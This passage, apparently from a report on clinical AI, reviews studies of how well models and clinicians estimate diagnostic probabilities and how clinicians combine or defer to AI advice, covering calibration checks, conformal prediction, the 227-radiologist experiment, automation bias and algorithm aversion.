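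If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the model gives the man with the opacity 64 per cent for pneumonia, 20 for fluid, 8 for blood and 8 for cancer, his set contains pneumonia and fluid.

The guarantee holds if the new patient is the same sort of patient as the other 99, because the score of his true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the old scores, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, and *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) states the guarantee on that condition. A new scanner or an earlier stage of disease breaks the assumption, as it breaks calibration, and the hospital then needs a new set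 of past patients.

When the assumption holds, conformal prediction makes errors at about the rate chosen in advance. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (2025) applied it to the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, using 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients to set the cut-offs, and the observed error rate closely matched the chosen one.

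But the promised rate is an average over all patients. If 5 per cent of patients have a disease, giving every patient a set that contains only "healthy" is right 95 per cent of the time and misses every case. A hospital can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis from past patients who had it, provided there are enough of them. The method also doesn't account for how harmful an omission would be. The man's set leaves out cancer, the one diagnosis for which he might need a CT scan. At a rate of 95 per cent, the cut-off might drop to 7 per cent, but his set would then contain all four diagnoses and give the radiologist no new information.

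In practice, prediction sets can be too large. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared the sets with several experts' diagnoses of the same cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the right class but often included unlikely ones too.

The size of the prediction set is probably its most useful feature for a clinician. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) gives the example of checking a prostate biopsy for cancer, where the set can contain "cancer", "benign", both or neither. If it contains both, the model can't distinguish between them at the chosen error rate. If it contains neither, the sample may be unlike those the model has processed before. A pathologist should review samples with either result first. The set can't replace a probability, because a clinician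 can't compare a list of diagnoses with a patient's threshold or combine it with a surgeon's estimate of 30 per cent.

### What to check before the model may prevail

If the model only advises, a clinician may catch some of its miscalibration. If its estimate is to prevail, the hospital has to find the miscalibration beforehand. The cases above suggest doing so in this order:

1. Write down the event, the period and the moment of decision. "Sepsis within four hours, before anyone has ordered antibiotics" is specific enough to test.
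2. Run the model silently on the hospital's own patients, so that its output can't influence their treatment or diagnosis. In the sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both.
3. Establish the diagnosis in patients with low outputs as well as high ones, at least in a random sample.
4. Draw the calibration curve, with its margin of error, and look hardest at the region around the threshold. An error between 70 and 90 per cent changes nothing if the threshold is 10.
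5. Repeat the curve for men and women, for age and ethnic groups, and for each site and scanner.
6. Recalibrate if necessary, and test the result on later patients.
7. Check that using the model costs less, by the threshold's own weighting of errors, than treating everyone or treating no one.

The fourth step needs more patients than many hospitals expect. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. If 5 per cent of patients have the disease, a hospital has to follow about 4,000 to reach that minimum. Checking a subgroup that makes up a tenth of them takes ten times as long. Small hospitals will have to pool their data or leave the final decision to the clinician.

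How often to repeat the checks depends more on the number of cases than on the time elapsed. The simplest check compares the number of patients who had the disease with the sum of the model's probabilities. When 100 cases are expected, chance alone will usually produce between 80 and 120, so an error as large as ADNEX's 23 per cent would be barely detectable. A hospital that expects 100 cases a month can run this check monthly, while one that expects 10 a month needs about ten months. Hospitals should redraw the full curves, including those for subgroups, after every 200 further cases. For common diseases, a yearly review is a sensible minimum.

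A model needs a new check immediately after certain changes, such as a new version of the model, a new scanner or laboratory assay, or a change in which patients other doctors refer. Until the model passes, its probability should be only advisory. The supplier of a language model accessed over the internet can change the version without the hospital installing anything, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of a change.

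## How well clinicians estimate probabilities and revise them after seeing a model's

A hospital can check a model against its own patients because the model produces a probability for each of them. Doctors rarely write theirs down, so researchers who want to assess clinicians' probabilities have to ask for them. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. Each read short cases and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians used published research to work out the correct answers.

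In one case, a 35-year-old smoker has a fever, a cough that brings up phlegm and worsening shortness of breath. Practitioners' median estimate of the chance of pneumonia before any X-ray was 80 per cent, but the evidence supported 25 to 42 per cent. In another case, a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors has a positive mammogram. The median estimate of her chance of breast cancer was 50 per cent, while the evidence supported 3 to 9 per cent. The median among fully qualified physicians was also 50 per cent, so inexperience doesn't explain the error.

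An estimate can be too high after a positive test because it started too high or because the practitioner read too much into the result. To separate these causes, Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's odds after the test by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio they had in effect applied. For a positive mammogram, the median ratio was 44, while the evidence supports 13 to 33. The last two columns of the table each correct one of the two mistakes. They are approximate because they are calculated from medians. All figures in the table are percentages, with the evidence-based values in brackets.

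| Suspected disease | Before the test | After a positive result | If only the starting estimate were wrong | If only the update were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 (25–42) | 95 (46–65) | 91 | 62–78 |
| Breast cancer | 5 (0.2–0.3) | 50 (3–9) | 41–63 | 8–12 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10 (1–4.4) | 70 (2–11) | 18–23 | 17–49 |
| Urinary tract infection | 20 (0–1) | 80 (0–8.3) | 69 | 0–8 |

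For three of the four diseases, most of the error in practitioners' final estimates came from their starting estimates. A practitioner who started at 5 per cent for breast cancer and applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have reached between 41 and 63 per cent, so the median answer of 50 was a good update from an inaccurate starting estimate. The exception was heart disease, where practitioners treated a positive exercise stress test as though it multiplied the odds by 21, when it multiplies them by less than 3. That mistake contributed at least as much error as the starting estimate. Practitioners underreacted to a clear mammogram, after which the median practitioner did not lower the probability of cancer at all.

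These practitioners were worst at estimating the pre-test probability, which is a problem for the view that a clinician should supply that number and leave the rest to a formula. Recalibration would be of limited help. They overstated the odds of pneumonia by a factor of about 8 and those of breast cancer by about 20, so a hospital would need a separate correction for each disease. They also disagreed widely. After the positive mammogram, a quarter of them put the probability of cancer at 30 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 80 per cent or more. It might work better to show the clinician how common the disease is among similar patients in the hospital's records, and ask her only how this patient differs.

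The practitioners had some excuses. Many worked in teaching hospitals, where serious disease is more common, and they had to answer without looking anything up. One told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". Morgan and colleagues also suggest that estimates for infections may be high because doctors often rightly give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely. After a clear chest X-ray, 72.5 per cent of the practitioners would still have treated the smoker for pneumonia. That could be the right decision at the true probability of 10 to 19 per cent, if the treatment threshold is low enough. But if a doctor says "50 per cent" because she intends to treat, her estimate already reflects the danger of missing pneumonia, and applying a low treatment threshold to it counts that danger twice.

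### Language models on the same cases

For *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases 100 times each in October 2023. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the comparison is instructive because the model made some of the same mistakes as the clinicians. Its average error was smaller than theirs before the test and after a negative result. After the positive mammogram, its median answer was 8 per cent, within the range of the evidence. For the disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, it correctly answered 2 per cent, while the median clinician answered 95 per cent.

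After a positive stress test, however, GPT-4's median estimate was 69 per cent and the clinicians' was 70, but the evidence supports at most 11. A doctor who had estimated 70 and then saw GPT-4's 69 would feel confirmed, and averaging the two would have left the error in place. GPT-4 did worse than the clinicians on the urinary infection case, which describes a man who has bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection. Some of the clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 put his chance of infection at 90 per cent.

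Part of GPT-4's advantage came from consistency. Before the urine test, its median estimate was further from the truth than the clinicians' (26 per cent against 20), but its average error was smaller (26 points against 32) because the clinicians' estimates varied so widely. That variation matters because a patient gets one clinician's estimate, not the median of 553.

A newer model avoided some of the error that GPT-4 shared with clinicians. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave o1-preview the same cases. It did modestly better than GPT-4 overall, and its estimates after the stress test were much closer to the evidence than those of either GPT-4 or the clinicians. The paper's emergency-department comparison also favoured the model over physicians. OpenAI has since replaced o1-preview too.

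Five short cases with agreed answers are a narrow test. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) used the records of 660 hospital patients and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The models' stated probabilities had an average AUC of about 0.51, hardly better than chance, and a conventional classifier trained on the same hospital's records did better for all three diseases. Llama3's probabilities for heart failure were off by 77 percentage points on average. Adding the patient's sex to the description reduced this error to 1 point, which suggests that its probabilities depended more on the wording than on the patient.

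The comparison favored the classifier because it was trained on that hospital's patients and the language models were not. Both language models are also small or old by current standards. Still, the patas' data consisted of blood pressures and laboratory values, which are closer to what a hospital has on file than a short written description of a smoker with a cough.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

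Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment with 227 radiologists to measure what happens when a clinician who has her own estimate sees a model's, which none of the studies above shows. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest for a Vietnamese hospital group. They read chest X-rays of 324 former patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, they used a slider to give the probability of each possible finding and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings: lung opacities, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

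Every radiologist saw the X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the model's probabilities, both or neither. The model was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

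Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the model and then again with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how the model's probability changed a radiologist's estimate for the same patient.

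To decide who was right, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if their five probabilities averaged above 50 per cent.

By that standard the model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. But the best statistical combination of the model's probability with a radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the model's did not. Some of that information came from the patient's history, though its effect was small. The radiologists' probabilities were about 22 percentage points from the experts' verdicts on average, and seeing the history reduced that distance by 4 per cent.

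Seeing the model's probabilities did not measurably improve the radiologists' estimates on average, although the gap between those estimates and the model's shrank by 18 per cent. The radiologists also took about 4 per cent longer over each patient.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. When the model gave a probability below 20 per cent, seeing it moved radiologists' estimates closer to the experts'. When the probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it moved their estimates further away and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few patients had model probabilities above 80 per cent to show the effect in that range.

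Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologist's unaided estimate. Seeing the model's output helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. This evidence is weaker, because the same pattern could arise partly by chance. A radiologist who says 2 per cent on one day may well say 6 per cent on another, with or without a model, and if the finding is absent, the second estimate will look like a deterioration. Sorting by the model's output avoids this problem, because the output doesn't depend on the radiologist's day-to-day variation.

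### Too little weight and too little allowance for overlap

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly could not do worse on average after seeing the output, so these radiologists must have been making some mistake. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the repeated readings. With L for log odds, as before:

L(estimate after seeing the output) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + *d* × L(own estimate)

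It resembles the pooling formula, but it describes what radiologists do, not what they should do. Bayes' rule requires *b* and *d* both to equal 1, provided that the likelihood ratio is the right one for somebody who has already seen the X-ray. The estimates were 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the model's evidence, and 0.88 for *d*, the weight on the radiologist's own estimate. A *d* of 0.88 changes that estimate little, turning 5 per cent into 7. The radiologists gave the model's evidence much less weight than their own, which is called automation neglect.

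Automation neglect explains why radiologists gained too little from the model, but it can't by itself explain why they sometimes did worse. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 6 per cent, the threshold for a CT scan is 10 per cent, and the correct estimate after seeing the model's output is 15 per cent. If she gives the output too little weight, her estimate will fall between 6 and 15 per cent. Below 10 she orders no scan, as she would have done without the model, and above 10 she correctly orders one. Neither decision is worse than her original one, although even a correct decision can turn out badly for a particular patient. Automation bias, which means giving the output too much weight, can make her decision worse. If the correct estimate were 9 per cent, she might raise hers to 12 and order an unnecessary scan.

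The harm came from overlap between the model's output and what radiologists had already seen. The equation fitted the data far better under the assumption that radiologists treated the two as independent. A statistic measuring misfit was 3 for this version, and 29 and 32 for two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake "signal dependence neglect", a more general form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

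Treating the model's output as independent of her own reading can make a radiologist revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of X-rays show a certain kind of opacity. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the probability at 60 per cent, and the model's output is 40 per cent. Compared with the base rate, 40 per cent looks like evidence for the opacity, since it multiplies the odds by 6. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate to about 70 per cent. But the model has analysed the same hazy patch, and its output is usually higher than 40 per cent on X-rays that look this suspicious to her. That is a reason to think the patch less worrying than it looks. If the right weights are 0.7 for the model and 0.4 for her, as in the surgeon's case, the pooling formula gives 52 per cent, so she should have lowered her estimate.

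The radiologists in the experiment did the same. When the model's output was between 20 and 60 per cent, those who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although correctly combining it with their own estimates would have produced lower ones.

She is better off for her automation neglect in this example, because giving the output full weight as independent evidence would have taken her from 60 to 90 per cent. Urging radiologists to trust the model more, without teaching them about overlap, could therefore worsen their readings of uncertain cases. Overlap also lowers the correct weight, so a weight of 0.26 does not mean that the radiologists used only a quarter of what they should have. The version of the equation that fully allows for overlap gives an estimate of 0.53 for *b*.

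To test the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how the radiologist should have responded to the AI's output, compared with how she would have responded to independent evidence. The table shows the change in percentage points in the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the experts' verdict, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Correct response, compared with the response to independent evidence | Share of readings | Change in the experiment | Change with a correct combination |
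|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Same direction, less far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The radiologists improved only where treating the evidence as independent did not make them adjust their estimates too far or in the wrong direction. The changes in the experiment, weighted by their shares, add up to almost nothing. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the changes would have added up to an improvement of nearly 8 points, about a third of the average distance.

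Fear of being sued could also explain why the radiologists raised their estimates, but not why they lowered them when the model's output was close to zero. A radiologist worried about missing something might report the higher of their own probability and the model's, but would then never lower an estimate.

### Sending cases to the model or to the radiologist

Radiologists don't combine evidence correctly. If they did, a hospital could show them the AI's output in every case they read. Agarwal and colleagues instead used a delegation rule to divide the cases. They inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a probability threshold of 33 per cent, and they set the cost of each reading at $10.

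Whether the model or a radiologist should decide a case depends on the cost of a missed finding. Nobody knows that cost, so the researchers calculated the best division of cases for a wide range of costs. For lung opacities, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more of the cases, but never more than 51 per cent, and they should read most of those without seeing the model's output. Seeing the output helped radiologists mostly on cases where the output was low, but on those cases the model alone did better than an aided radiologist. On uncertain cases, radiologists did better without the output, which leaves few cases that a radiologist should read with it.

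The division of cases with the fewest costly mistakes would also save $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read everything. The best division would be very different if radiologists combined evidence perfectly. The share of cases that should go to a radiologist with the model's output would then rise steeply once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000 per miss, the model should decide 21 per cent of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

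The calculation treats one finding at a time, so it overstates the saving in many hospitals. A radiologist who opens a chest X-ray also looks for broken ribs and misplaced tubes. If the rule leaves it to the model to detect an opacity but she still has to read the film for other findings, she saves little time. The rule fits best when the referring doctor has asked one clear question.

The case for keeping the model's output away from radiologists also depends on the mistakes they currently make. Agarwal and colleagues say the result holds unless these mistakes can be corrected, and their experiment did not try to correct them. The training they gave radiologists covered how accurate the model was, but not how to allow for the fact that the model and the radiologist had seen the same image.

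### Five experts, an old model and no patients to follow

The experiment measures agreement with five specialists, who can be wrong. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of shadow and the model doesn't, the model's correct output counts as an error. There was no easy alternative, because many chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients whose X-ray already looked suspicious. The results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the experts' average was clearly above or below 50 per cent, and when they used the average itself instead of a yes or no. This rules out a few borderline verdicts as the source of the harm, but all five specialists could still be overlooking the same things.

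The model's age affects the size of the effects more than the mistakes that cause them. A better model would presumably give fewer outputs in the uncertain middle, where the harm occurred, so showing its output might help on average even if radiologists kept treating it as independent. Radiologists would also have less to add. The 51 per cent and the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 come from CheXpert and these 324 patients, so a hospital shouldn't apply them to a current product.

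The readings did not affect anyone's treatment, and the study did not track patient outcomes. People may take less care when nothing is at stake. However, the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same films in clinical practice, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

They also had little time to get used to the model, and habits change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a model that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the model flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the model was usually right, or they may have begun to check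 less, since each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. Patients' mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but neither that nor the falling rejection rate shows which explanation is correct.

### Which radiologists gain

Although the average effect in the experiment was close to zero, 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the model's help. If a hospital could tell in advance which radiologists would improve, it could show the model's output only to them. The obvious candidates are inexperienced and less accurate radiologists.

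Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for predictors of who gained from AI assistance among 140 of the radiologists, using 15 findings. Years of experience did not predict who gained, nor did specialising in the chest or having used AI tools before. The size of a radiologist's errors without the model was not a reliable predictor either.

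The same data appear to show that AI helps weaker radiologists most if researchers measure skill and benefit on the same patients. A radiologist who reads a film badly by chance without the model will probably do better the next time, even if the model doesn't help her. The bad reading therefore makes her look less skilled and the model look more helpful. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same patients, each additional point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra benefit. When they used separate patients, the association was no longer statistically significant. Claims that AI helps weaker doctors most are suspect unless the researchers measured skill and benefit on separate patients.

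Radiologists gained more from seeing the model's output when it was closer to the experts' verdict, and inaccurate outputs made them perform worse. A hospital can't use this to decide which patients to use the model for, because it would have to know the diagnosis first.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, considering accuracy together with a simple form of calibration, which Yu and colleagues had not done. He measured calibration as the gap between how confident a radiologist was on average and how often she was right. For example, of two radiologists who are both right on 88 per cent of findings, one might be 89 per cent confident on average and the other 97 per cent. In Martin's analysis, radiologists like the first gained more from the model. Among radiologists with similar gaps, the less accurate gained more.

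This makes sense if the people who benefit most are those who make mistakes and know it. An overconfident radiologist could learn as much from the output but is less inclined to use it. An earlier paper, also co-written by Martin, found the same pattern in an experiment where online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21.

The effects are small, however. A radiologist whose accuracy was one standard deviation below average gained 0.7 percentage points more than an average radiologist, and one whose calibration was one standard deviation better than average gained 0.5 points more. Across all the radiologists, accuracy rose from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent. The main analysis found no average gain, but the two results are compatible because Martin scored 15 findings instead of two and counted only whether each probability fell on the right side of 50 per cent.

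The associations are also fragile. Accuracy alone just missed statistical significance. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither accuracy nor calibration was significant, and calibration was no longer significant when Martin measured it separately at different levels of confidence. The analysis included only 30 to 60 patients per radiologist, so chance can easily shift one radiologist's accuracy by more than the half-point at issue. A hospital therefore could not use these traits to decide which of its radiologists should see the model's output.

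## Whether clinicians can tell when the model is wrong

Accurate outputs helped the radiologists in that experiment and inaccurate ones harmed them, so they would have gained a good deal from knowing which were which. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this ability by having people answer a question, see the model's advice and then answer again. They leave out cases in which the first answer already agreed with the model, because keeping it doesn't show whether the person was relying on the model or on themselves. The other cases give two measures:

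relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a radiologist reads 200 X-rays for signs of pneumonia. On 40, she is wrong at first and the model is right. She corrects her answer on 28 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70. On another 20, she is right at first and the model is wrong. She keeps her answer on 12 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. On the remaining 140, she and the model are both right on 130 and both wrong on 10.

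The table compares her with two colleagues who gave the same first answers. One always copies the model. The other changes his mind less often, and never when the model is wrong.

| Reader | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.70 | 0.60 | 75% | 85% |
| Colleague who copies | 1.00 | 0 | 75% | 85% |
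| Cautious colleague | 0.50 | 1.00 | 75% | 85% |

The radiologist, the cautious colleague and the colleague who copies the model have the same average accuracy. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner on which the model does worse, so that it could correct 20 of their errors but mislead them on 40 X-rays. If their habits stay the same, the cautious colleague still gains 10 correct answers from the advice, while the radiologist loses 2 and the colleague who copies loses 20.

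The two measures also have to be read together. When the radiologist and the model disagree, she switches to its answer 70 per cent of the time if it is right and 40 per cent of the time if it is wrong, so she can partly tell the difference. Someone who can't tell switches equally often in both cases, and for a yes-or-no question their two measures add up to 1.

By this test, the 200 online participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment did badly. They judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was right half the time. Those who saw the advice without an explanation corrected 29.6 per cent of their wrong answers when the model was right, and abandoned 28.1 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong. They were reluctant to change their minds and could hardly tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 per cent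 of right answers they kept as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

A trust questionnaire would not have shown this. Participants who also saw explanations corrected 38.9 per cent of their wrong answers, but their average trust in the model was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.45 without explanations. Clinicians' trust ratings can also differ from their behaviour. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but accepted half of them.

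### Wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

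Three doctors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with a correct leading diagnosis was 18 points lower in the group with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they must have lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

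Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have had this effect. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the aim as measuring automation bias, but the trial can't test their objection because both groups received ChatGPT's advice. Testing it would require a third group to receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, presented as the opinion of an experienced colleague. If that group did just as badly, the harm would come from wrong advice in general and not from any special deference to AI. A fourth group with no advice would show how many of the errors physicians make without help.

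An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), comes close to the third group. It gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI. Both groups of doctors were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the stated source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as AI, but they followed it just as much.

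This supports the objection, although a line of text labelled "AI" in 2021 differs from a fluent page written by a current language model. Why doctors follow wrong advice makes no difference to the patient's outcome, but it may affect the remedy. If doctors defer to AI in particular, teaching them how often it errs might help. If they are swayed by whatever suggestion they see first, they should probably make up their own minds before seeing any.

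A comparison group without advice matters because doctors and models often make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. An AI system generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. The doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) when the suggestion was displayed, and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) when it was hidden. Counting all 29 matches as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate it, and even the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

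The same caution applies to the most alarming figures, which come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent and 20 per cent correctly. Part of each gap exists because the correct suggestions helped. But it is hard to believe that radiologists working alone would get only 20 per cent of these mammograms right, so the wrong suggestions probably caused much of the gap.

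The harm done by wrong advice is about as well established as anything in this field. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that such advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. It is still unclear how much of this harm is specific to AI.

### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

None of these doctors learned during the experiment whether the advice had been right. In practice, clinicians sometimes find out what happened to their patients, which might help them recognize a bad model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who had to learn from outcomes that an AI was wrong. Their task was treatment rather than diagnosis.

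Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label.

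The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

When physicians followed the label, their results seemed to confirm it. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, simply because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To detect this, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients, but a typical physician had left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

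A physician who started out believing the label was also not entirely unreasonable to keep believing it. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the observed recovery rates can easily differ by 15 or 20 points even if the true rates are the same. One physician's patients could show that the labels were not hugely informative, but were too few to show that the labels were worthless.

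The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Because 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, its correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Some of them may have reported the share of treated patients who recovered, 70 per cent, instead of comparing it with the share who recovered untreated. That would explain the 67.6, but not the lower rating for the other patients, who recovered just as often.

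Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that nobody had told these doctors whether the AI had been validated. In practice, they would also know something about the disease. The experiments also don't show that the doctors made the mistake because the labels were attributed to AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, anonymous internet users made the same mistake with patient labels that were not explicitly attributed to AI. This also supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

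### Rejecting a model after seeing it err

People can also trust a model too little. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when its forecasts were better than a human's. This algorithm aversion would be harmful in medicine, because even an excellent model soon makes a visible mistake. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a clinician who learns the outcome of every case has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in her first 20 patients.

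One mistake can put people off an algorithm, yet 60 patients did not put Vinas's physicians off theirs. A likely reason is that Dietvorst's participants could see when a forecast was badly wrong. Vinas's physicians could not recognise the error from a single recovery, because some patients with "low sensitivity" should recover anyway, so it was visible only in the frequencies. Qazi's physicians and Dratsch's radiologists had no feedback at all, and the radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row. Users are therefore likely to lose confidence too easily in a model whose errors come to light one by one, but they can keep trusting a miscalibrated model for years.

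Whether clinicians answer before seeing the advice also seems to matter. Schemmer's participants committed to an answer first and mostly stuck to it, whereas Gaube's doctors saw the advice together with the X-ray and mostly followed it. Agarwal's radiologists don't fit this pattern well, since they gave the model's evidence too little weight even though most of them saw its output and the film at the same time. But they were specialists working in their own field, and expertise also makes people rely less on advice. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which reviews this literature, notes that people give algorithms substantial weight particularly when they are not experts in the subject. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues found that they relied more on correct than on incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall.

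Dietvorst's later work suggests that giving people a little control over an algorithm's output is an easy way to reduce their aversion to it. A hospital that wants clinicians to follow its model could let them adjust the probability by a few points. That would make them more willing to use the model, but it would not help them notice when the model was wrong.

### Explanations

The most studied remedy is to show clinicians an explanation of the model's diagnosis. A radiologist who sees that a model based its diagnosis on a metal clip in the corner of the image ought to discount that diagnosis. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that they were right 73 per cent of the time without help, 75.9 per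 cent with a standard model, and 77.4 per cent when they also saw its explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy, and explanations did not prevent this. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients.

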